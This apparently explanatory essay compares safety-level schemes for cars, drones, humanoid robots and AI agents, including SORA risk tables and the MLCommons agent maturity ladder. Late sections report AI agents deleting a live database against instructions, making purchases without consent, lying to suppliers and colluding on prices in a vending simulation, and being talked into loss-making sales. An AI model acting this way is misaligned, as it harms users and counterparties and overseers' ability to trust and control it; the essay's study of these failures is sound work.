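Car engineers use a procedure called *decomposition* that looks like adding levels. Developing a single part to ASIL D is difficult and expensive, so ISO (2018) lets them split the requirement between two parts that back each other up. *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of engineering notes, gives the example of an electric power steering unit whose ASIL D requirement becomes two ASIL B requirements. The main processor runs the function, and a separate safety channel backs it up. If the levels are numbered from 1 for A to 4 for D, the two Bs add up to a D. This is uncomfortably close to the remark Redmill overheard about two SIL 2s making a SIL 3.

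The split is sound only if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. But if one in ten of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a loss of power, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often, even though each channel is as reliable as before.

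*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that parts that are not independent enough each inherit the original level. If an ASIL D requirement were split between two channels that share a weakness, both would still have to meet ASIL D. To justify a split, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for anything the two channels share, trace how a fault in it could reach both, and identify what would stop it. Using different programming languages, compilers and suppliers for the two channels makes a shared mistake less likely.

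Independence is harder to show for a self-driving car or a robot that relies on learned software. The same fog may blind two cameras with separate wiring, even though neither is broken. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures may both miss a child in a dinosaur costume. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis to such limitations, as well as ordinary faults.

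The same caution applies to T levels. Bolting an arm that deserves T3 on a bench to a wheeled base that deserves T3 in a corridor does not make a T3 robot. The assembled robot needs its own assessment, because the arm's tests assumed a still floor and the base's tests assumed a load that does not swing. The T0–T5 researchers note that parts can each be reliable or even verified and still fail to form a trustworthy system, because their assumptions conflict.

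### A profile without a total

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model avoids these problems by having no overall score. Steinmetz and colleagues, who work at Sandia and Los Alamos National Laboratories and Virginia Tech, rate an AI system separately on five dimensions:

- *Performance characterisation*: how well people know its accuracy on the task.
- *Bias and robustness quantification*: whether anyone has measured its systematic errors and how it copes with changed conditions.
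- *Transparency*: whether users can understand and predict its outputs.
- *Safety and security*: protection against misuse, attacks and leaks.
- *Usability*: how well the interface, training and documentation suit the user.

Each dimension has four levels. At level 1, nobody has usefully addressed the dimension. At level 2, someone has taken basic steps, at level 3 the work is systematic, and at level 4 it is comprehensive. For performance, level 2 requires a result on a similar task. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the task itself, with some estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires a measurement of how well the person using the system does the job.

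The researchers rated two systems. One is ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, used to answer questions about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in Italian seismic recordings.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
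| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT had done well on public science tests, but these were not tests of nuclear science, and the only public set of nuclear questions the researchers knew of had 100 items. The model also gave users no measure of its uncertainty. OpenAI kept its weights private, which limited transparency to level 1. PhaseNet's performance was much better understood, because tests on the Italian data showed that it found about 80 per cent of the wave arrivals, give or take 5 points. But nobody had measured its robustness or protected it against misuse, and using it required programming skills.

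The minimum rating for both systems is 1, which suggests that they are equally immature. The mean is 2.0 for ChatGPT and 1.6 for PhaseNet, which suggests that ChatGPT is ahead. Neither number would help a seismologist, who needs the five separate ratings to see where PhaseNet is weak. She can probably program, so she may not care about its 1 for usability, but its 1 for robustness should worry her if she plans to use it outside Italy.

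The model uses a weakest-link rule within each dimension: a system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. ChatGPT had some level 3 protection against misuse but stayed at level 2 for safety and security, partly because users had to send their questions to OpenAI. The rule seems reasonable, since the requirements within a dimension are more alike than the dimensions themselves. But it also discards some information, such as ChatGPT's level 3 protection, before anyone calculates a total.

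Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria are subjective. They want an expert who knows the system to rate it. They give one set of ratings for each example and do not test whether another expert would agree. Reporting the ratings as a profile avoids combining them with bad arithmetic, but it does not make the individual ratings more reliable.

### How much a buyer loses with one number

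Buyers have good reasons for wanting a single rating. A retailer comparing 30 robots on five dimensions does not want to study 150 ratings, and with six levels on each dimension there are 7,776 possible profiles. If the publisher of a scale does not provide an overall rating, some buyers will average the five ratings themselves. Publishing the lowest of the five as the overall rating is better than leaving buyers to average them.

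Profiles can sometimes be ranked without a total score. The shop robot is rated 4, 4, 3, 2 and 3, and its rival is rated 2 on every dimension, so the shop robot is better on four dimensions and equal on the fifth. A buyer can choose between them without a formula, unless price matters more. ChatGPT and PhaseNet each lead on some dimensions, so which is better depends on what the user needs.

The T0–T5 paper proposes measuring a robot's *safe-success rate*, the share of trials in which it completes the task without an unacceptable violation. This rate alone can hide important differences between robots. Suppose two robots each make 1,000 restocking trips and complete 900 of them safely, a rate of 90 per cent. On the other 100 trips, one robot stops and asks for help, while the other finishes the task but bumps into a customer each time. The paper therefore recommends also reporting safe failures,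 unsafe successes and unsafe failures separately. It advises against merging different kinds of evidence into a single score, which is slightly at odds with a scale that ends in a single T level.

NASA's compromise seems the best option. A supplier would publish the minimum and the profile together, for example "T2 (4, 4, 3, 2, 3)", along with the task and setting they apply to. The retailer could use the 2 to rule out robots for Saturday afternoons, then look at the ratings in brackets to see whether a few months of testing might change that decision.

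## Why one threshold does not fit every robot and operating domain

A robot that completes 99 per cent of its lifts may be good enough to stack boxes of cereal, but a robot with the same score that lifts hospital patients would drop one in a hundred. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assumes no universal performance threshold and no common level of acceptable risk for embodied systems (AI systems that act on the physical world through a body). It mentions this only briefly, with little argument.

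No single required failure rate or success score can be right for every embodied system. Some minimum rules could still apply to all of them, such as a ban on exposed live wires, and so could a common limit on how many people robots may kill. But such a limit would itself require different failure rates, because the same failure kills more people in some places than in others.

### How many people are underneath

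Drones are the simplest example, since a falling drone mainly endangers whoever happens to be below. The number of deaths to expect from one crash is the number of people per square kilometre, multiplied by the area the drone strikes and by the chance that a person in that area dies. Dividing the target death rate by this number gives the permitted failure rate:

permitted failure rate = target death rate ÷ (people per km² × area struck in km² × chance of death)

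Suppose, for illustration, that the target is one death per million flight hours, and that a crash strikes 10 square metres and kills anyone there.

| People per km² | Permitted failures per hour | One failure in | Failure-free hours needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 50 hours | 150 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 5,000 hours | 15,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.000002 | 500,000 hours | 1.5 million |

The last column uses the 3/*n* rule for 95 per cent confidence. A farmer could collect 150 hours in a few weeks, but 1.5 million hours would take one drone 171 years of continuous flight.

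If regulators applied the farm's limit everywhere, drones over the densest districts could kill someone every 100 hours. Applying the city's limit everywhere would mean the farmer needed a drone 10,000 times as reliable as the target requires. The farmer would probably hire a helicopter or send someone up a ladder instead, which may well be more dangerous.

The area struck is also uncertain. EASA models it on a fixed-wing aircraft crash, which affects more ground than other kinds of crash, so the estimate is conservative for a multicopter.

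### One drone at two sites

European regulators use a more elaborate version of this calculation, version 2.5 of JARUS's Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The tables are in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). An operator starts with the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the most crowded area it could fall on:

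| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people taking part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Apart from the first row, each step down the table generally means about ten times as many people. The full table covers aircraft up to 40 metres across.

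The operator then finds the air risk class, which runs from *a*, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to *d*, where the drone is likely to meet them. The two classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL):

| Air risk class | Ground 1 or 2 | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *b* | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
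| *c* | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| *d* | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Above ground risk class 7, the flight falls outside SORA and needs the kind of certification used for conventional aircraft.

A drone three metres across with a top speed of 35 metres a second might survey a large, remote farm one day and a city centre the next, both times in class *b* airspace and with no extra precautions.

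| | Remote farm | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| People per km² | Under 5 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 7 |
| SAIL | II | VI |
| Safety objectives the operator must show | 11 of 17: ten at low robustness, one at medium | All 17 at high robustness |
| Proof that the design is sound | A statement from the designer may be enough | A type certificate from EASA |

At SAIL IV, EASA checks the design and issues a verification report. At SAIL III and below, the national authority may accept the designer's declaration.

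"Robustness" combines integrity and assurance, and equals the lower of the two:

| Assurance | Who vouches for the safeguard | Low integrity | Medium integrity | High integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The operator declares that it works | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium | The operator declares it and normally supplies evidence | Low | Medium | Medium |
| High | The authority, or a body it appoints, verifies it | Low | Medium | High |

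The farm survey therefore rests largely on declarations, while outsiders have to check every safety objective for the city flight.

EASA calls the SAIL "not quantitative" in a document that also links it to an acceptable rate of losing control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, from the Estonian transport authority Transpordiamet, gives that hourly rate as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL. This means less than one loss of control in 100 hours on the farm and less than one in a million hours over the city, a 10,000-fold difference that matches the illustrative calculation.

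Operators can also lower the ground risk class. Suppose the city operator fits a parachute that makes an impact much less deadly and flies only when streets are nearly empty, which cuts the number of people at risk by about 90 per cent. With medium robustness, each measure lowers the class by one point, so the class falls from 7 to 5 and the SAIL from VI to IV.

The operator must also consider the surrounding area, in case the drone flies away. This drone covers 6.3 kilometres in three minutes at full speed, so the operator must calculate the average population within that distance of the permitted flight zone. If a crowd of 100,000 gathers for a festival within a kilometre of the farm, the SAIL II drone needs the strictest containment, and if the crowd exceeds 400,000, it cannot fly. The SAIL VI drone would need only basic containment in either case, because its operator has shown that it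 very rarely goes out of control.

### When stopping is dangerous

The drone calculation varies only the permitted failure rate. For some robots, failure rate may be the wrong measure, because the usual safeguard works only for certain types of robot body.

Most industrial robots become safe when someone cuts the power. A bolted arm comes to rest, and engineers can certify the stop function up to SIL 3, but a walking humanoid falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap". A balancing robot has to keep controlling its joints to stand still, so its safe state depends on the same control software that may have gone wrong. Nobody yet has a certified way to bring it to that state.

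Suppose a robot arm and a humanoid have identical stop circuits that fail once in 10,000 uses. About one in 10,000 of the arm's stops is then dangerous. If the humanoid also falls in one of every 20 stops because it loses power mid-stride, its stops are dangerous about 500 times as often, and a more reliable circuit would barely reduce that rate.

False alarms also matter more for a humanoid than for a robot arm. An arm that stops too readily mostly loses production time, so engineers can make its sensors very cautious. Any unnecessary stop could make a humanoid fall on someone, and a toddler could be trapped underneath. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written with an IEEE study group, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, usually with a hard shell of metal, plastic or carbon fibre.

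Locking the joints does not solve this, because a humanoid with its brakes on can still topple. The study group sketches five levels of response to an emergency stop or power failure:

- Level 0: cut the power to everything.
- Level 1: apply the brakes.
- Level 2: curl up, to endanger a smaller area.
- Level 3: look at the surroundings and move to a safe position.
- Level 4: always move in such a way that a sudden collapse would miss anyone nearby.

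Level 0 is fine for many robot arms that are bolted in place. A humanoid in a crowd probably needs level 3 or 4, and even level 3 has problems, since a robot that throws out an arm to keep its balance may hit someone. Under many safety standards, a stop must not create new hazards.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares a good emergency response to a self-driving car pulling over. Whether a humanoid's emergency routine will work depends on the robot's state when the routine begins. It may work if the robot is standing but fail if it begins half a second later, when the robot is on the stairs.

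A robot holding a person has a similar problem even if it is bolted to the floor. If a sensor fails while it is lifting a patient out of bed, it should not simply stop as a welding arm would, because that could drop the patient or leave them stuck in mid-air. It may have to lower the patient back onto the bed or hold them steady until a nurse takes over.

Prather and Keller report that failures per hour are a poor measure of falls, because a humanoid may fall on a wet floor even when every part works as designed. The study group suggests measuring how often the robot keeps its balance or recovers. The bolted arm has no equivalent score, so the two robots need different measures as well as different pass marks.

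### Standards for different bodies

Robot safety standards already vary their requirements by body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, divides them into two classes. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a Class I robot must meet three limits:

- Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- It moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second.
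- It presses with no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes.

Every other robot is in Class II. The limits apply to what the machine could physically do, so a manufacturer can't get a strong arm into Class I by adding software that slows it down. The force limit comes from research at the University of Mainz, which found that 50 newtons was below the onset of pain for every part of the body tested.

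Safety functions on a Class I robot need only reach SIL 1, or level b on the related performance level scale, which runs from a to e. Class II requires SIL 2 or level d. This is sensible because a failed safeguard does less harm on a robot that is too weak to hurt anyone.

But the required level also depends on the job. A weak, slow arm becomes dangerous if someone attaches a welding torch. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the installer may then need level c or higher. If stopping the arm depends on both the robot's level b function and a higher-level one on the tool, the combination generally stays at b. To reach the required level, the installer has to improve the robot's function or add separate protection.

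Other kinds of robot have their own standards, with gaps between them:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around; robots in public places, homes and hospitals |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial sites; it has no tests for active balancing |
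| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that balance actively | Homes, shops and other places open to the public |

The wheeled shop robot belongs in the first row while it works behind its warehouse fence. ISO (2025) excludes service robots in places open to the public, so the retailer needs a different standard once the robot moves to the shop floor, even if its hardware and software stay the same.

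The standards would leave a gap for a humanoid in the same shop. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. But ISO 13482 relies on stability tests designed for wheelchairs, which don't cover robots that balance themselves or can take a step to avoid falling.

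### Severity, comparison and consent

Two robots that fail equally often and endanger equally many people may still need different thresholds, partly because their failures can differ in severity. A small cleaning robot that bumps into an ankle once a day is a nuisance, but a humanoid that falls on someone once a year is a serious hazard. A limit on "unsafe contacts" that counts both kinds equally would wrongly rank the cleaning robot as more dangerous.

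People also judge a machine against whatever it replaces. SORA's target for drones, borrowed from crewed aviation, allows one death on the ground per million flight hours. At 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about 0.27 per million hours of driving. If regulators gave driverless cars the drone target, the cars could kill nearly four times as many people per hour as human drivers do. The comparison is rough, because the road figure includes people inside the cars and the drone figure covers only bystanders, but it shows how much the choice of baseline can change the acceptable death rate.

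Some robots have no obvious human baseline. A retailer could look up how often human shelf-stackers injure customers, but the records probably miss most minor accidents. A care home might find that its staff drop patients more often than anyone had assumed. A lifting robot could then be safer than the staff even with a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a warehouse.

Consent also makes a difference. SORA's targets protect people who are not involved in a flight. EASA expects those who are involved to accept the risk explicitly and with full information, and the operator must still take appropriate measures to protect them. If a film crew closes off the whole area under the three-metre drone and everyone inside has agreed to take part, the ground risk class falls from 7 to 1, even though the drone may be just as likely to hit someone in a square full of extras as in one full of shoppers.

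Most people would accept that distinction for a stunt performer. It is weaker for warehouse staff who would lose their jobs if they refused to work beside a robot, and it does not apply to a child in a shop. Prather and Keller have separate levels for robots used around trained people, untrained people, and vulnerable people such as children and patients. Risk rises from one group to the next, partly because fewer people know how to react. Many in the last group also can't meaningfully consent.

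### The case for a common threshold

There are still good reasons to want a common threshold, most obviously to make comparison easier. If every robot had to meet the same failure rate, a buyer could easily compare an arm, a cart and a humanoid. With a separate threshold for each use, "meets the required level" means something different every time.

A manufacturer would like to test a robot once and sell it in many countries and industries. Prather and Keller warn that separate standards bodies may issue fragmented or conflicting rules for humanoids, which would slow adoption and erode public trust. The panel in *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) hoped that clearer standards would reduce ambiguity for customers and regulators, but it also advised companies to start with the use case and define operating boundaries early.

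The most serious worry about letting thresholds vary is lobbying. Every industry would have a reason to argue for a lower threshold, and a single threshold for all of them is harder to weaken.

*A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) gives some evidence on this by running example flights through the old and new SORA tables. Although neither aircraft had become safer or more dangerous, a small multicopter flown over a Madrid park went from SAIL II to SAIL IV, and a larger fixed-wing drone over a populated area went from SAIL V to SAIL IV.

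All three researchers worked for companies in the drone business. They want regulators to make some reductions in risk class easier to claim and to let operators use the old version for a few more years. They helped write the new version, since JARUS lists them as contributors, along with staff from DJI, Wing, Amazon Prime Air and dozens of national regulators. A manager from Wing, a drone delivery company, was one of the drafting team's two leaders.

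The new tables generally put drones, especially small ones, in higher ground risk classes, so this does not show that companies weakened the rules. Some of the industry's objections also seem reasonable. The population maps for low flights use squares 200 metres across, so an inspection drone over an empty yard may be classed as if it were flying over the flats next door. But people need to understand maps, crash areas and parachutes to judge such objections, and the companies affected usually know more about these than the public does.

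Operators may also try to draw a flight zone's boundaries to get a better result. EASA tells them not to add areas they do not intend to use just to change which population counts as nearby. Even when operators act in good faith, their inputs can be wrong. Maps based on census data often show shopping and business districts as unpopulated because nobody lives there, although they may be crowded at noon. A universal threshold would avoid this error only because it ignores how many people are present.

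### Fixing the target and varying the requirement

SORA compromises by fixing how many deaths on the ground are acceptable and letting the requirements on the drone vary. This deals with part of the lobbying problem, because an operator who wants a lower SAIL has to show that fewer people are at risk or that a crash would do less harm. Outsiders can check those claims more easily than a claim that an industry should be allowed to cause more deaths because it is new or economically important.

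But even SORA does not use one target for everything. Its limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers separate them.

The difference may make more sense in terms of deaths. Suppose a collision in uncontrolled airspace kills two people in a light aircraft, and a collision in controlled airspace kills 200 in an airliner. Both targets then allow two deaths per 10 million hours. This is only one way to reconcile them, and EASA's stated reason is that both match the safety of crewed aviation. Airline passengers may also expect more protection than the pilot of a light aircraft. Setting a common target therefore requires deciding whether to count crashes, deaths, or deaths among people who did not choose the risk.

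A target set per flight hour also doesn't limit total deaths. If 1,000 drones each fly eight hours a day over a city, they fly about 2.9 million hours a year, and the target permits almost three deaths. With 100,000 drones, it permits almost 300, even if every operator complies. People under a busy delivery route might reasonably want a limit on the risk to each resident as well.

SORA counts only deaths, partly because authorities rarely miss them. It leaves out privacy and damage to critical infrastructure. A target for deaths would be almost useless for the shop robot, which could break many people's toes without killing anyone. The retailer needs a target for injuries, and someone has to decide which injuries count toward it.

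The compromise still seems better than either extreme. With a common risk target, people have to defend exceptions openly, as with SORA's two limits for collisions. A common target works best within a field where the harms are similar. Nobody has shown that one target could cover drones, surgical robots and toys.

Comparing robots requires common measurements more than common pass marks. A laboratory could push every humanoid with the same force and publish how often each one stays upright. A factory might accept a score that a nursery would reject. Prather and Keller propose shared stability tests of this kind, with thresholds that depend on the setting.

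### What a domain profile contains and costs

A domain profile puts these decisions in writing for one field of use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists six things it should define. The right-hand column shows what a profile for restocking shops at night might say, with invented details:

| What the profile defines | Restocking a closed shop |
|---|---|
| Task and operating domain | Crates of up to 10 kg, trained staff only, dry and level floors |
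| Capability and safety thresholds | 98 per cent of crates in the right place; less than one injury in a million hours |
| Safeguards and fallback | Slows near people; puts its crate down before switching off |
| Tests and evidence | Staff standing, crouching and stepping out from behind shelves; results checked by an outside laboratory |
| Monitoring, intervention and reporting | A named employee can stop the robot; the shop reports every injury within a day |
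| Reassessment, downgrade, suspension and renewal | A new gripper means new tests; a serious injury suspends use |

A profile for Saturday afternoons would need changes in nearly every row. The tests would have to include children and pushchairs, and the shop could not assume that anyone near the robot had been trained. The robot might meet T3 under the night profile but only T1 under the Saturday profile.

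Profiles take years to write. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the latest revision of the industrial robot standard took nearly eight years. Work on the standard for balancing robots began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the work. The draft, which was out for committee comment in mid-2026, covers only the robot. A second part on installing and using these robots is to follow.

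The number of profiles can also grow quickly. Prather and Keller discuss nine uses for humanoids, from warehouse work to childcare. If each use needed separate profiles for fixed, wheeled and balancing robots, there would be 27, even without separate profiles for day and night or for adults and children. Each profile would need experts to write it, laboratories to test against it and regulators who understood it. A company that wanted to sell one general-purpose humanoid for all nine uses would have to make a separate case for each.

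Regulators can limit the number of profiles by writing them only where the differences change what a robot must do. The study group thinks existing guidance is enough for some uses and recommends classifying robots by what they do instead of creating a separate classification for humanoid robots. Profiles could also share tests, so a new profile might need only a few extra scenarios and different thresholds.

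Operators can also skip the full SORA procedure if their plans fit one of the standard scenarios or ready-made risk assessments that European regulators publish for common kinds of flight. The same approach could work for a robot that restocks closed shops, since thousands of shops have similar aisles. It would be harder for humanoids, because nobody has enough experience with them to say what a typical use looks like. Until someone does, manufacturers bear most of the burden of proving that each of their humanoids is safe.

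## Using levels to organise benchmarks

Every domain profile needs tests, but nobody has written them for most of the jobs that companies want to give AI agents. MLCommons (2025) asked its community which evaluations they would need if they were deciding in 2026 whether to launch an agent that could place orders or issue refunds.

McGregor and colleagues would like a benchmark to support statements such as, for example, that customers of an airline's agent successfully book flights 99.9 per cent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 test bookings in a row without a failure, and it covers only one property of one agent on one task. Testing seven properties on 1,000 tasks would take 7,000 benchmarks, all of which would need regular maintenance.

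### The ladder

The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, published as version 0.1 in December 2025, puts these properties in order. The examples of failure are all for an airline's agent:

| Level | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R0: Research grade | Is there evidence that an agent may be able to do the task? | Low scores on a research benchmark |
| R1: Capable | Can it do the task in ordinary circumstances? | Books Paris instead of London |
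| R2: Bounded | Does it stick to its task? | Tries to buy concert tickets |
| R3a: Confidential | Does it protect private information? | Reveals which flight a customer's ex-girlfriend is on |
| R3b: Controlled | Does it consult the user and get consent? | Charges a saved card without asking |
| R3c: Robust | Can it handle unusual or unclear requests? | Assumes that "Portland" means the one in Oregon |
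| R4: Secure | Does it resist attack and misuse? | Sells a first-class ticket for $1 when told to |
| R5: Reliable | Is it predictable, fair and able to explain itself? | Upgrades men four times as often as women |

R0 uses benchmarks that researchers have built for their own purposes. Once an agent does well on one of these, MLCommons can build a more trustworthy R1 test for the same task. It builds the R2 test once an agent has passed R1, and so on. The three R3 tests can run in parallel.

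MLCommons illustrates this with four invented agents that order stock for a corner shop:

| Agent | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3a | R3b | R3c | R4 and R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BodegaBot | 98% | 90% | 95% | Pending | 84% | 23% | Not eligible |
| InventoryAI | 95% | 54% | Not eligible | – | – | – | – |
| Clive-3.7 | 83% | 51% | Not eligible | – | – | – | – |
| CarLogic | 81% | 51% | Not eligible | – | – | – | – |

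Testing everything would take 32 sets of results, and the rule cuts this to 12. It saves more work on tasks that no agent can do yet, because nobody has to build the R2 test.

The drawback is that buyers can use an agent while MLCommons is still building the R2 test, when they know that the agent works but not whether it stays within its task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Agents would be tested for such failures at R2 and R3b, after they had already been rated capable on the ladder.

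### What a failed test shows

McGregor and colleagues draw conclusions about ability from failure on research benchmarks, but not from success. If every agent fails a benchmark for airline bookings, they conclude that no agent can do the job. An agent that succeeds may have the ability or may have exploited a quirk of the test, so success at R0 only justifies building an R1 test.

There is good reason to distrust success on a benchmark. In December 2025, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed the results of one kind of agent because the software around the model contained examples from the test.

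Failure is less conclusive than they suggest, though. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. If all 24 were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 52 per cent. The most accurate agent listed scored 58.8 per cent, so at least some of them can be passed, but a low score may still be due as much to faults in the test as to the agent.

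An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its high setting, appears twice on the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, with scores of 56 and 18 per cent. A failed test therefore shows only that one model failed with one set of software. If MLCommons takes such a failure as proof that no agent can do the job, it may delay the R1 test while companies are already using agents that can.

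### Four runs in a row

The first version of the ladder covers four tasks:

- *Airline booking*: the agent books, changes and cancels flights in a simulated airline with 2,000 reservations.
- *Retail orders*: it handles returns, exchanges and changes for a simulated shop with 1,000 orders.
- *Telephone support*: it fixes faults partly by guiding a simulated customer, who has to change settings on the phone.
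- *Vending*: it runs a simulated vending machine business, which includes emailing suppliers and setting prices.

For the first three, the measure is how often an agent succeeds at the same task four times in a row. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each run has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of doing this. To reach 90 per cent over four runs, it would need to succeed on about 97.4 per cent of individual runs.

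The calculation changes if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the other. It scores 90 per cent on single runs, and still 90 per cent when a task counts as passed only if all four runs succeed. This agent is much easier to work with, because its owner can learn which task not to give it.

McGregor and colleagues found no agent good enough at the first three tasks to justify an R1 test. On telephone support, the chance of at least one failure in four runs was still too high. Vending was the only task where they thought performance might justify the next test. They set no numerical pass mark for R0 and leave the decision to judgement.

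### Scores since then

By spring 2026, the best text-based agents completed about 85 per cent of tasks on a single run, according to Sierra, the company behind the first three benchmarks. That implies they would complete between 52 and 85 per cent of tasks in all four of four runs, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. Newer models have come out since, so the best agents are probably better now.

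Agents that speak with customers scored much lower at first. *τ-Voice* tested voice agents on the same kinds of task, and they completed 31 to 51 per cent even with clear audio, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5 in text. The voice agents ran on different models, so the change from text to speech may not explain the whole gap. Sierra reports that the best voice score rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, so a developer who ruled out voice agents because of the first result would have been relying on outdated evidence within months.

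For vending, the ladder counts a profit of $10,000 as 100 per cent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, but in a different version of the test, where three models ran competing machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the ordinary version.

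*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude won partly by lying to suppliers and breaking 11 agreements with its rivals, including some to fix prices. A benchmark that measures only money does not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of earning it.

No R1 test or later version of the ladder seems to have appeared. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions a team responsible for advancing the agent standard, but no finished version. The consortium released an agent benchmark in July 2026, but it measures how efficiently computer systems run agents (Xu, 2026, *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*).

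Other benchmark makers have responded to rising scores by writing harder tests of capability. The best agents scored about 37 per cent on Sierra's newer banking tasks and about 34 per cent on version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. These tests help researchers compare models, but even a score of 95 per cent on the banking tasks would not show that an agent keeps customers' details private. Under the ladder, benchmark makers would put some of the effort that goes into harder capability tests into R2 and R3 tests instead.

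### Is security too late at R4?

McGregor and colleagues give two reasons for testing security so late. An agent that leaks information, strays from its task or breaks down in unusual circumstances has little chance of resisting an attacker. Security testers also mostly look for ways to make an agent break the earlier requirements, so they can reuse the earlier tests.

Some evidence also supports testing capability first, because an agent that fails a task every time still counts as consistent. Among the agents listed in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the least accurate, at 21 per cent, had more consistent results across repeated runs than the agent ranked first for reliability.

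But the other properties do not necessarily improve as capability does. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured how consistent they were, how well they coped with faults and rewording, and how well they predicted their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, these properties improved much less than accuracy did.

By design, the ladder lets buyers deploy capable agents that attackers could exploit. In one invented example, an agent called CarLogic negotiates car sales online. It may reveal the lowest price the dealer would accept, but a manager approves every deal. The example draws on a real case in which a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. With a manager's approval required, such a promise would embarrass the dealer but cost it little money.

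An agent that can complete sales by itself has no such protection. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a real shop, and Anthropic employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. An agent on a public website may meet customers who try the same thing on its first day, so its required level should include R4 from the start.

The best order for building tests is therefore not always the best order for allowing use. Discrimination shows this even more clearly than security does, because the ladder doesn't test for it until R5, so an agent could reach R4 while giving men more upgrades than women. "Not eligible" in the security column means that nobody has checked the agent's security, though it looks like a formality.

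### From the benchmark to the workplace

Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* distinguishes evidence of a robot's capability from evidence that it is ready for a particular workplace. A hospital delivery robot may navigate a corridor perfectly but be of little use because the lifts are busy or staff have changed their routines. A robot may also have a good record only because an engineer keeps restarting it. If nobody logs the restarts, staff at the next hospital will not know that they need such an engineer.

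Ando, who works at Panasonic, wants tests to follow a robot through installation, a pilot at one site, a move to a second site, a software update and degraded conditions such as a lost network connection. To count as ready, a robot would have to meet a minimum standard for each of safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the limits of its site, however well it did its job. This is stricter than the ladder, which lets an agent advance through three levels before anyone tests its security.

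The proposal is conceptual and includes no new data. Ando sets no thresholds and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such ratings predict how robots perform in the field. The proposal's most useful part for now may be a simple reporting card on which researchers would have to write "not measured" next to anything they had not tested.

### EmbodiedGovBench

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, have tried to measure some of what ordinary robot benchmarks leave out. They ask whether a robot:

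- uses only the abilities it has permission to use
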